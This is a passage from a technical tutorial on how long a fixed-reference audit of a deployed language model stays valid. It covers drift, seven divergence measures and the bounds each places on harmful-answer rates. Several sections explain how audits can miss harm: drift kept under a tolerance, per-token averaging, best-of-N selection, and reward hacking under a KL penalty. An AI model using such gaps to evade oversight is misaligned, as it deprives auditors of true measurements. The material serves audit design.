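# How long an audit of a deployed AI system stays valid when its outputs are compared with a fixed reference

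## What a fixed-reference audit measures and how its result goes out of date

An audit of an AI system measures the system's outputs against a standard, and usually someone other than the system's maker carries it out. The typical audit happens once. An auditor sends the system a batch of test inputs, scores the outputs and reports a number, such as an error rate or a difference in how the system treats two groups. Other people then rely on that number for months. In New York City, for example, employers who use AI tools in hiring must have an outside auditor check those tools for bias. As Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), this rule, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023, and the result of one audit serves as evidence for up to a year.

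AI systems change after they are audited. A provider retrains the model, puts a new version behind the old name or edits the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, and users start asking for different things. Some auditors therefore store a baseline and compare later outputs with it. A *fixed-reference audit* is an audit whose score depends on a stored distribution of outputs or inputs that stays fixed even if the system changes. Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know what other information, besides its date, is required to draw conclusions about the current system.

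Suppose that on 1 March an auditor sends a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to an assistant built on a large language model (LLM). A judge (a second language model with a scoring rule) labels 9,000 answers helpful, 990 refusals and 10 harmful. The harmful-answer rate of 0.1% is the *audited property*, the quantity the auditor cares about. The three shares, 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001, form the *reference distribution*, which stays fixed after 1 March. The *deployed distribution* consists of the shares of the same three categories for the system in service at a given later time. If these are 0.850, 0.147 and 0.003 on 1 September, refusals have grown by about half and harmful answers have tripled. Any change of the deployed distribution away from the reference is *drift*, whether or not it is harmful. In practice, an auditor has to estimate the September shares from a sample.

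### Three claims that rest on the same audit

An audit might find that a system's harmful-answer rate was 0.1% on 1 March. If the auditor measured properly, that result will always be true of that date, but it may stop describing the system that people use. Facchini describes an audit result as a dated claim about an object that the provider controls, and defines its *temporal validity* as the period over which it still truly describes what the audited model name returns. That period can end in two ways. In *version drift*, the name still stands for the same model, but the provider serves it differently, with other safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. Neither change alters the stored result, so an auditor cannot tell from the result itself when it went out of date.

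"The deployed distribution is within this distance of the reference" is a claim about the present. Somebody has to choose the distance, and the claim does not measure harm, so it can be true and still mislead. In the example, 5% of the answers have changed category, which an auditor might well accept, but the rate of harmful answers has tripled, and that increase is a small part of the 5%.

"The test detected no change" is a still weaker claim, because it describes one test on one sample. Suppose the auditor tests only 1,000 prompts in September to save money. At the new rate of 0.3%, there is about a 20% chance that the sample will contain no more than one harmful answer, and one is the number the auditor would expect at the March rate.

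The last two claims, "no change detected" and "within this distance", are easy to confuse because the same statistical methods serve both. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that the distance between the old and new distributions is at most ε, and its test raises an alarm once there is enough evidence against that hypothesis. If the alarm never comes, the auditor can claim only "no change detected". To support "within this distance", the auditor must instead start from the hypothesis that the distributions are more than ε apart and gather enough data to reject it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) covers such tests for whole distributions.

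*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests whether giving older and newer versions of LLM judges the same background facts closes the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.039 to +0.158. The interval includes zero, so the study did not detect an effect. That alone does not show that any effect is small, but an equivalence test excludes effects of 0.143 standard deviations or larger. An effect of 0.1, which some readers might consider important, remains possible.

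### What moves, and what an auditor can freeze

It helps to write the harmful-answer rate out in full. Let π(x) be the share of prompt x among all prompts, M(y | x) the probability that the assistant gives answer y to it, and h(x, y) equal to 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then, summing over all prompts and answers,

rate = Σ π(x) · M(y | x) · h(x, y).

The auditor does not have h and uses the judge in its place, so the March figure is computed from the test prompts, the March model and the March judge. The rate that matters to users in September depends on different prompts, possibly a different model, and whatever counts as harm by then. Each of these factors can change independently of the others.

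Users' inputs change first, without anyone deciding to change them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the standard term *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs alone, when the relation between input and correct output stays the same. The distinction also applies to assistants, but the model's own behaviour can change too. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes a shift in prompts, which a frozen model can face, from a shift in performance on the same prompts, which an update to the deployment creates.

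Those updates need not change the model's weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the parts of an agent that can change its behaviour: the model, the prompt and policy settings, persistent memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on the whole agent. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies reselling access to a model often put their own instructions before the customer's request, which changes the wording of the answers but not the underlying model. This change would count as drift in an audit of the service but not in an audit of the model.

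The rule linking outputs to harm can also change while prompts and answers stay the same, which is usually called *concept shift*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that may still place the footballer Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. The answer became wrong without any change to the question or the model. The same thing happens with harm when a law changes or a piece of advice turns out to be dangerous.

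An LLM judge behind a provider's interface can be silently updated in all the same ways as the assistant. Zhang and Yang distinguish three effects such an update can have on a set of scores. All scores can shift together, which recalibration repairs; some items can trade places in the ranking, which only rescoring fixes; or the judge can lose its resolution. They found a loss of resolution when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of 300 stored research proposals. 93% of the scores landed on a single value, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The final score had stopped carrying information, but the new judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated clean proposals from flawed ones. The same replacement did no such damage on 48 code review samples, so a check of the judge on one kind of material is little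 evidence of how it performs on another.

An auditor who updates the written safety policy but keeps the same judge may still be measuring against the old policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave judges changed safety definitions and found that they were generally unlikely to revise their verdicts where the new definition differed from what they already treated as unsafe.

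What a later comparison can establish depends on which pieces the auditor kept.

| Kept from March | Run afresh in September | A difference can come from | Stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and judge | The assistant | The model, its instructions or its tools | New kinds of user request; a changed rule for harm |
| Prompts and responses | The judge | The judge alone | Everything about the assistant |
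| Judge and summary shares | The assistant, on live traffic | Users or the assistant | Which of the two moved |
| Summary shares only | The assistant on live traffic, and the current judge | Users, the assistant or the judge | Which of the three moved |

(Random variation between two runs of the same system comes on top in every row where the assistant or the judge runs afresh.)

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) bases its method on the second row. Before monitoring starts, Li sets aside a collection of items with human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones. If the assistant gets worse, the scores on these items are unaffected. This is deliberate, because it lets a team that sees falling scores tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

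Keeping the prompts from an audit is easy, and it lets a repeat audit rule out one explanation for changed answers. Facchini, who repeated a venture-screening audit after a year, could show that the two prompt files were identical byte for byte, so no difference in the answers can come from the prompts. But the software had not stored which model actually answered in the first round. Billing records partly supplied this information for most models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, and the collection code is the only evidence for the identity of the one model available in both years. Facchini therefore offers version drift as an interpretation of the change, not as a proven cause.

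The reference can also be a frozen model instead of a file of old answers. Richter and colleagues send every new prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, score both answers between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, and compare the two distributions of scores. A frozen model lets auditors use prompts that nobody had thought of when the baseline was set, which stored answers don't allow. But when only the provider can run the model, stored answers may be all an outside auditor has.

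### Harmless drift and the tolerance

Much drift is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a sensible warning system should ignore benign shifts and respond to those that raise the risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of expected loss, defining a shift as harmful when it raises the loss too far above a benchmark set under the original, satisfactory conditions.

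The amount a system's inputs change can be a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) constructs three artificial drifts from MASSIVE, a multilingual collection of requests to voice assistants. In the first, the requests change from Portuguese to English. Nearly every word is new, but the frozen model's accuracy on the requests it decides by itself rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In the second, types of request absent from the training data start to arrive, and accuracy falls by 6.0 points. In the third, the requests keep coming as before but two pairs of labels swap meanings, and accuracy falls by 9.5 points. A comparison of inputs alone would rate the first drift as enormous and miss the third, which lowered accuracy the most. These cases were constructed from one dataset, so they show that a larger change in inputs can come with a smaller loss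 of accuracy, but not how often this happens.

The *tolerance*, ε, is the amount of drift an audit allows before it reports a change. Richter and colleagues describe two possible users. A company that keeps fine-tuning its own model wants to detect drastic side effects, so it can set ε high. A regulator who has certified a model and can reach it only through the provider's interface may want ε at or near zero.

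The tolerance must be measured from a fixed point. Lonkar warns that a series of local improvements can hide a decline relative to an earlier baseline. His framework, which has not yet been tried on a real agent, therefore compares protected capabilities with a fixed, versioned reference, using margins set before the evaluation. In the running example, suppose the company accepts any update that raises the harmful-answer rate by at most 0.03 percentage points over its predecessor, and ten updates in a row each raise it by 0.02. All ten pass, and the rate ends at 0.3%. If the company compared each update with the March reference instead, the second would fail, because the total increase would by then be 0.04 points.

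### Seven measures of distance

A *divergence* turns two distributions into one number that is zero when they are equal. P denotes the March shares (0.900, 0.099, 0.001) and Q denotes the September shares (0.850, 0.147, 0.003), with pᵢ and qᵢ for the shares of category i. Logarithms are natural. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) includes four of the measures below.

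| Measure | Formula for categories | March against September | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ ∣pᵢ − qᵢ∣ | 0.050 | 0 to 1 |
| KL divergence, reference first | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.0112 | 0 to ∞ |
| KL divergence, deployed first | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) | 0.0128 | 0 to ∞ |
| Chi-square divergence | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ | 0.0301 | 0 to ∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2 | 0.0030 | 0 to 0.693 |
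| Population Stability Index | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.0240 | 0 to ∞ |
| Wasserstein distance, categories at 0, 1 and 10 | smallest total of share moved × distance moved | 0.068 | 0 to 10 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, same-category kernel | √ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.069 | 0 to 1.414 |

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The shares changed by −0.050, +0.048 and +0.002. The absolute changes add up to 0.100, and total variation is half of that, so no single rate, including the harmful one, can have changed by more than 0.050.

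*KL divergence* is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the distribution named first. With the reference first, the three categories contribute 0.0514, −0.0391 and −0.0011, which sum to 0.0112. Reversing the order gives 0.0128. The difference is small here but can be larger. If the March audit had found no harmful answers, the value with the deployed distribution first would be infinite.

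*Chi-square divergence* divides the squared change in each category's share by that category's share in one of the two distributions, so a change of a given size counts for more in a rare category. Harmful answers contribute 0.004 of the 0.0301 total, although their share moved by only 0.002. Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ on the order of the arguments, which determines whose shares go in the denominator. With the September shares there, the total is 0.0199.

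The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the results. It stays finite when a category is empty in one of them, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) therefore recommends it when some categories are small.

The *Population Stability Index* (PSI), a common industrial drift score, is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions over a fixed set of bins, which here is 0.0112 + 0.0128 = 0.0240. By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more means action is needed, though Ba notes that these thresholds have no statistical derivation. September's assistant gives three times as many harmful answers, yet its PSI is far inside the "little change" band. Like KL, PSI has trouble with empty categories, and one remedy used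 in industry is to set the affected term to zero. If an audit's reference contained no harmful answers, this remedy would leave harmful answers out of the score.

*Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total, over all the probability moved, of amount times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. Someone has to choose how far apart the categories are. With helpful answers at 0, refusals at 1 and harmful answers at 10, a share of 0.048 moves one unit and a share of 0.002 moves ten, for a total of 0.068. Placing harmful answers at 100 would give 0.248 from the same data.

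*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen class. A kernel, a rule for how similar two outputs are, determines the class. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares text from a commercial interface with reference text, stresses that the kernel determines both what the test means and how much it can detect. Wang and colleagues apply one of the simplest kernels to an agent's choice of tools: 1 if two samples come from the same test situation and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' shares in each category. For the three categories of the assistant's answers, that sum is 0.002500 + 0.002304 + 0.000004 = 0.004808, and its square root is 0.069. The last term comes from the tripling of the harmful-answer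 rate and is less than a thousandth of the total.

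## How far a score can move for a given amount of drift

In March, 0.1% of the assistant's answers were harmful. Suppose that in September an auditor knows how far the deployed distribution is from the March reference, but not the new harmful-answer rate, and wants to know how high that rate could be. This can happen when a provider publishes a distance but no new safety results, or when the auditor can compute a distance from the model's probabilities but cannot afford to label thousands of answers.

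How far a score can move depends on which distance the auditor has. Each distance gives a *sharp bound*, a limit that some deployed distribution reaches, so the auditor can't lower it without knowing more about the system. The bounds hold if the distance is the true one, not an estimate from a sample, and if the judge and the definition of harm stay the same.

### Total variation

Let P be the reference distribution, Q the deployed one, and h a score between 0 and 1. The change in the average score is

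E_Q[h] − E_P[h] = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ.

Some categories have gained share and others have lost it, and the gains and the losses each add up to the total variation. The sum is therefore largest when h is 1 on every category that grew and 0 on every category that shrank, and it then equals the total variation. In the running example, the score that moves the most is "refused or harmful", which rose from 0.100 to 0.150.

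An auditor usually has one score in mind and does not know Q, so the worst case is a distribution that turns a share ε of the answers from harmless to harmful and leaves the rest unchanged. A total variation of 0.050 therefore allows a harmful-answer rate of up to 5.1%, although the actual September rate is 0.3%. A score on another scale can move by at most the total variation times the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

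### KL divergence

Let r₀ be the reference rate of harmful answers and r the deployed rate. The KL divergence with the deployed distribution first splits into three parts:

KL(Q‖P) = kl(r‖r₀) + r · KL(among harmful answers) + (1 − r) · KL(among harmless answers),

where kl(r‖r₀) = r ln(r/r₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)) is the *binary KL divergence*, which compares only the two rates. None of the parts can be negative, so if the whole divergence is at most κ, then kl(r‖r₀) is at most κ too. The highest r that satisfies this is the limit.

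With r₀ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the share of harmful answers can rise to at most about 0.82%. It reaches that limit if all the drift goes into raising this share, leaving the proportions within the harmful answers and within the harmless answers unchanged. The share of harmful answers then grows by a factor of 8.2 and all others shrink by 0.7%, which gives shares of 0.8935, 0.0983 and 0.0082. The same amount of drift also allows harmful answers to disappear, which takes only 0.001 nats. If the 0.01 nats refer to the divergence with the reference first, the limit rises to about 1.35%, so an auditor who receives a KL figure needs to know which distribution comes first.

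This works for any event whose reference rate the auditor knows. For example, *conformal prediction* produces sets of candidate answers that omit the right answer no more often than a chosen rate, provided new cases resemble the calibration data. If the miss rate was 10%, a drift of 0.01 nats can raise it to 14.5%.

Graded scores need a more general formula. Choose a number λ > 0 and multiply the reference probability of each answer by e^(λh), so that high-scoring answers become more common. Dividing by the new total, Z(λ) = Σ pᵢ e^(λhᵢ), makes this a distribution again, P_λ. Statisticians call the operation *exponential tilting*. Writing out the divergence from P_λ gives

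KL(Q‖P_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − λ E_Q[h] + ln Z(λ).

The left side cannot be negative. Rearranging, and using the fact that KL(Q‖P) is at most κ, gives

E_Q[h] ≤ (κ + ln Z(λ)) / λ.

This bound holds for every λ, so the auditor can use the λ that gives the lowest value. That value is the sharp limit, because the left side of the identity is zero when Q is the tilted distribution, and one choice of λ gives the tilted distribution a drift of exactly κ. If κ is large enough to put all the probability on the top score, the limit is the top score. With this *dual formula*, the auditor searches over one number instead of all distributions.

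Suppose the judge scores helpful answers 0, refusals 0.2 and harmful answers 1. The March average is 0.0208. With a budget of 0.01 nats, λ is about 1.66 and the average can rise to 0.0315. At that maximum, 86.3% of outputs are helpful answers, 13.2% are refusals and 0.5% are harmful answers. Some of the drift goes into increasing refusals, so the harmful-answer rate stays below the 0.82% it could reach if all the drift went into increasing harmful answers.

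Many papers instead use a shortcut, *Pinsker's inequality*, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2). Here that bound is 0.071, which allows a harmful-answer rate of about 7.2%, nearly nine times the exact limit. For small changes, kl(r‖r₀) is roughly (r − r₀)² / (2r₀(1 − r₀)), and Pinsker's inequality in effect replaces r₀(1 − r₀) with its largest possible value, 1/4. This makes the limit much too loose for rare harms, where r₀(1 − r₀) is far below 1/4, but makes almost no difference when the event happens half the time. From a reference rate of 50%, the exact limit is 57.06% and Pinsker's is 57.07%.

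### Chi-square divergence and Wasserstein distance

For chi-square divergence, with the reference shares in the denominator, write the change in the average score as

Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)(hᵢ − h̄),

where h̄ is the reference average. Subtracting h̄ makes no difference because the terms pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) add up to zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the change to √(χ² · Var_P(h)), where Var_P(h) is the variance of the score under the reference. For an event with a rate of 0.1%, the variance is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, so a budget of 0.01 allows an increase of 0.0032, to about 0.42%. The worst distribution changes each answer's probability by a percentage proportional to hᵢ − h̄. It exists as long as no probability has to become negative, and here none does.

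A chi-square budget of 0.01 is stricter than a KL budget of 0.01. The distribution that takes the harmful-answer rate to 0.82% has a chi-square divergence of 0.051, five times the budget.

For Wasserstein distance, let L be the *Lipschitz constant* of the score, the most the score can change per unit of distance. Moving a small share of probability by a distance d changes the average score by at most L times that share times d. Summed over all the moves, the change is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. The change reaches this limit when the score changes at rate L, in the same direction, along every route that probability takes.

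With helpful answers at 0, refusals at 1 and harmful answers at 10, the score rises fastest between refusals and harmful answers, by 1 over a distance of 9. So L is 1/9, and September's distance of 0.068 allows an increase of at most 0.0076, to 0.86%. If the auditor places harmful answers at 100 instead, September's distance becomes 0.248, L becomes 1/99, and the limit drops to 0.35%. The answers are the same in both cases, but on the second scale each additional harmful answer uses so much more distance that September's total allows fewer of them.

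For free text, L may have no useful value. Changing one digit in a medical dose can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one, and the two texts can be almost equally far from everything else. If a harmful answer can be arbitrarily close to a harmless one, L is infinite and the bound places no limit on the score. Smoothness is more plausible for numerical inputs. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) bounds how much a frozen predictor's risk fluctuates over time by measuring how sensitive its output is in the directions in which the inputs move. The bound needs an extra term for changes in risk that don't arise from this sensitivity, such as a change in the right answer. On data from a 128-dimensional array of gas sensors, training the predictor to be smooth along four directions estimated before deployment worked better than using random directions.

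The table gives the highest possible harmful-answer rate for a budget of 0.01 on each measure and for the September system's actual distance. The argument for KL also gives the figures for PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because merging answers into "harmful" and "harmless" cannot increase either measure.

| Measure | Limit at 0.01 | September distance | Limit at that distance | Where the extra harmful answers come from |
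|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.10% | 0.050 | 5.10% | Any harmless answers |
| KL, reference first | 1.35% | 0.0112 | 1.48% | All harmless answers, in proportion |
| KL, deployed first | 0.82% | 0.0128 | 0.95% | All harmless answers, in proportion |
| Chi-square | 0.42% | 0.0301 | 0.65% | All harmless answers, in proportion |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.40% | 0.0030 | 1.27% | All harmless answers, in proportion |
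| PSI | 0.64% | 0.0240 | 1.10% | All harmless answers, in proportion |
| Wasserstein (0, 1, 10) | 0.21% | 0.068 | 0.86% | Refusals only |
| MMD, same-category kernel | 0.92% | 0.069 | 5.76% | Helpful answers and refusals, in equal amounts |

The limits in the fourth column all hold for the same system, so an auditor who knew every distance could use the lowest, 0.65%. The true rate of 0.3% is below all of them. A PSI just under the usual threshold of 0.10 is compatible with a rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 3.0%, even when harmful answers have their own bin.

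### Per token and per response

Language models write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a KL figure may describe one token or a whole response. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the figure for a response is the sum of the divergences at each token, given the text so far, averaged over the text that the deployed model writes. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 5 nats per response.

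With 5 nats of drift, the harmful-answer rate can rise from 0.1% to nearly 80%. Pinsker's inequality gives no limit here, because its bound on the change in the rate, √(5/2), is greater than 1. The exact bound stops limiting the rate at ln(1/0.001), about 6.9 nats, when every answer could be harmful. At 0.01 nats per token, drift reaches that level after 691 tokens.

A per-token average also does not show where the drift occurs. The new model could match the old one almost everywhere but differ sharply at the few tokens that determine whether it refuses a dangerous request or begins to comply. Long stretches of unchanged text then lower the average without making the answer safer. For example, dividing September's 0.0128 nats per response by 500 tokens gives 0.000026 nats per token, which looks negligible even though harmful answers have tripled.

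### Successive updates and long tasks

The total variation distance between the original output distribution and the latest one is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, by the triangle inequality. If each of ten updates moves the distribution by at most 0.005, the last version is at most 0.05 from the original. The distance reaches 0.05 if, for example, each update turns another 0.5% of the answers from harmless to harmful. It is smaller than the sum if a later update undoes an earlier one.

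KL divergence does not add up in this way. Suppose three updates each stay within 0.01 nats of the version before. The harmful-answer rate can rise from 0.1% to 0.82%, then to 2.4%, then to 4.8%. Adding the three figures gives 0.03 nats, which would imply a rate of at most 1.6%, but the distance between the first and last versions in this example is 0.14 nats. Each update made harmful answers less rare, so a further increase of the same size required less divergence. This is another reason to measure drift from a fixed reference.

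Small differences can also build up within a single task when an agent makes many decisions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, derive a limit on this buildup as part of a method for training agents that answer questions by searching and reading. To measure the value of one decision, the method returns to a saved point, tries another action and lets a frozen copy of the agent finish the task. As the agent learns, the frozen copy goes out of date, much as an audit reference does.

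Suppose that in every situation either agent can reach, the total variation between their choices of next action is at most ε. The proof imagines the two agents working side by side, with the same tool results and with their random choices paired so that they agree as often as possible. They agree at each decision with probability at least 1 − ε. Over L decisions, the probability that they ever part ways is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L. If they never do, they get the same score, and if they do, a score between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. So the average scores differ by at most

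1 − (1 − ε)^L ≤ Lε.

This limit is also reached exactly when the old agent never deletes the only copy of a file, the new one does so with probability ε at every step, and one deletion ruins the task. The failure rate then rises from zero to 1 − (1 − ε)^L. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, an agent can take up to 16 actions. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 14.9% for 16 decisions and 39.5% for 50. If mistakes are easy to correct, the real gap may be much smaller.

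When an auditor starts from a KL figure, the limit depends on the order of the calculation. Meng and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality to each decision. For 0.01 nats per decision, that gives ε = 0.071 and a limit of 69% over 16 decisions. Adding the KL divergences first gives 0.16 nats for the task, and applying Pinsker's inequality to that total gives a limit of 28%. If the auditor also knows that the old agent failed in only 0.1% of tasks, and the deployed agent comes first in the KL divergence, the exact formula limits the new failure rate to 5.3% for the same drift.

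An audit of the difference between two scores needs twice the allowance, since one score can rise while the other falls. Meng and colleagues double their limit for this reason when they compare two branches of a task. Likewise, in an audit of how a system treats two groups, if the distribution for each group can move by ε, the gap between their rates can change by 2ε.

### Pre-written answers and the model's own

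Some audits score answers from a fixed collection instead of the model's own. The collection is often a dataset in which people have marked the better of two replies to each prompt. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares the two kinds of audit mathematically. Both use the same prompts, but the answers come from the model in one and from whatever process produced the dataset in the other.

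If the loss lies between 0 and some maximum, the average losses in the two audits can differ by at most that maximum times the total variation between the two distributions of prompts and answers. Because the prompts are the same in both audits, this total variation is the average, over prompts, of the total variation between the model's answers and the stored ones. Razeghi gives a limit twice as large, which is correct but can be reached only if losses can also be negative.

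That average is probably close to 1. Let m be the probability that the model, given a prompt from the set, would write one of the stored answers word for word. The stored answers have probability 1 in the dataset and m under the model, so the total variation is at least 1 − m. For answers of several sentences, m is tiny. The bound then barely limits the difference between the harm in the dataset and the harm in the model's own answers.

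The fixed-answer average in Razeghi's formula depends only on the prompts, the stored answers and the loss, so replacing the model leaves it unchanged. This suits Li's method of checking a judge against stored items, but it means the average cannot detect a change in an assistant. A test does depend on the model if it records which of two stored answers the model gives the higher probability. But if the two answers together have a probability of one in a million, the test leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unexamined. It cannot show how often the model asks for clarification or refuses, because the model does not generate the answers.

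### A worst-case bound compared with measured failures

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) offers a rare test of how close real systems come to these limits, one in which both the drift and the failures were known exactly. The paper studies design problems in which a cheap predictive model, called a surrogate, screens many candidates and picks the most promising, to save the cost of testing them all.

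The experiment used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 small neural network designs with recorded accuracies after training. In each of 120 rounds, an auditor draws 100 candidates and looks up the true accuracy of the one the surrogate ranks highest. The auditor then uses the twelfth-lowest of these 120 accuracies as a floor. This procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of later top-ranked candidates will fall below the floor, as long as the candidates keep coming from the same distribution.

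Ma and Zhao then changed the distribution by mixing in more candidates from the weakest third. If the total variation is β for one candidate, it is at most 100β for 100 candidates, so the worst-case failure rate is 20% plus 100β. They measured the actual failure rate for 12 surrogates at four levels of drift.

| Drift per candidate (β) | Worst-case failure rate | Measured failure rates of the 12 surrogates |
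|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6–17% |
| 0.033 | 100% | 7–18% |
| 0.098 | 100% | 6–19% |
| 0.197 | 100% | 7–22% |
| 0.393 | 100% | 8–27% |

The worst-case bound already exceeded 100%, and so was uninformative, at the smallest drift tested, 0.033. The measured failure rate first exceeded 20%, and only slightly, at a drift of 0.197, about six times as large. The formula 100β is a simplification, but the sharper expression 1 − (1 − β)^100 is still 97% at β = 0.033, and adding the original 20% again gives a bound above 100%.

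The bound failed to predict the result because a surrogate picks the candidate it rates highest out of 100, and adding weak candidates rarely changes which one that is. Ma and Zhao tested only drift towards weak candidates, arguing that stronger ones could only make failures less common. They did not test the more dangerous kind of drift, in which the new candidates are weak but the surrogate rates them highly.

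Other results in the same paper show that such errors occur in practice. If a share p of candidates is badly overrated, the top-ranked of N candidates is overrated with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probability reaches this limit when the surrogate ranks every overrated candidate above all the others. On NAS-Bench-201, a linear surrogate's top-ranked candidate was overrated in 95% of pools of 100 and in all pools of 1,000. On another task, the ordinary audit found that two surrogates built by the same recipe overrated similar shares of candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%, but in pools of 1,000 one never ranked an overrated candidate first and the other always did.

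An audit of single drafts can understate how often users see harmful answers if the assistant writes several drafts and shows the one a ranking model prefers. If each of 100 drafts has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the ranking model always picks a harmful draft when there is one, the audit will measure a rate of 0.1% but users will see harmful answers about 9.5% of the time. This can happen even if the model that writes the drafts has not drifted.

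### Using a worst case

A sharp bound covers every change within the budget, including changes by a provider who is trying to get past the audit, but it doesn't give the probability of the worst case. September's total variation allows a harmful-answer rate of 5.1%. This means the distance alone cannot rule out that rate, not that the actual rate is likely to be close to it.

For KL divergence, the worst case can also arise without bad intentions. Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the model they started with. The ideal solution is the exponentially tilted distribution, with the reward in place of h. If the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that the audit counts as harmful, training moves the system towards the distribution that reaches the bound. An update that only changes the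 tone of the answers may produce just as large a KL divergence without changing the harmful-answer rate.

More information can lower the limit sharply. Suppose the auditor of the September system knows that the total variation is 0.050 and also counts refusals, which is much easier than finding rare harmful answers. If refusals have grown by 0.048, harmful answers can have gained at most 0.002, because all gains together must add up to 0.050. The limit then drops from 5.1% to 0.3%, which is the true rate.

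The auditor can also start from the largest acceptable change in a score and calculate how much drift to tolerate. Guaranteeing that the harmful-answer rate has at most doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%, requires a total variation of at most 0.001 or a KL divergence (with the deployed distribution first) of at most 0.00039 nats per response. For 500-token responses, that KL limit is less than a millionth of a nat per token.

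## What each divergence sees and what it misses

The choice of divergence matters little when every category grows or shrinks by a small percentage. Then the KL divergence in either direction is about half the chi-square divergence, PSI is about equal to the chi-square divergence, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about an eighth of it, as Ba notes. The choice matters more when a category grows or shrinks many times over, because these ratios no longer hold. This happens when a new kind of harm appears or an old safeguard disappears.

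The table shows three such changes. Each concerns a single behaviour, and the calculation sorts answers only by whether they show it. The chi-square divergence divides by the reference shares.

| Change in the behaviour's share of answers | Total variation | KL, reference first | KL, deployed first | Chi-square | Jensen-Shannon | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one in a billion to 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.151 | 100,000 | 0.0035 | 0.161 |
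| From one in 10,000 to 1% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.98 | 0.0032 | 0.046 |
| From 1% to one in a billion | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.161 |

Total variation is the same in all three rows because it depends only on how much probability moved. PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are symmetric, so they give the same value whether a behaviour appeared or vanished. Chi-square is most sensitive to a new behaviour, but that sensitivity comes from dividing by a tiny reference share, usually the number the auditor knows least well.

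### New behaviours and dropped ones

The two directions of KL differ so much because they average over different answers. KL with the reference first averages over the old system's answers, while KL with the deployed distribution first (papers on training often call this the *reverse* KL) averages over the new system's answers.

A lemma by Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, makes the difference exact. Suppose an update leaves the assistant as it was in most of its answers and adds a new behaviour in a share e of them. The deployed distribution is then

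Q = (1 − e)P + eH,

where P is the reference and H is the distribution of the new answers. The new system still gives every old answer with at least 1 − e times its old probability, so the ratio P/Q is never above 1/(1 − e). KL with the reference first is the average logarithm of this ratio, and therefore

KL(P‖Q) ≤ −ln(1 − e).

For e = 0.01 the limit is 0.01005, whatever the new answers contain. They could be jokes or instructions for making a poison.

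With the deployed distribution first, the new answers enter the average, and each contributes the logarithm of how much more likely it has become. If the old system gave answers of this kind with probability q, smaller than e, the divergence is at least

e ln(e/q) − e.

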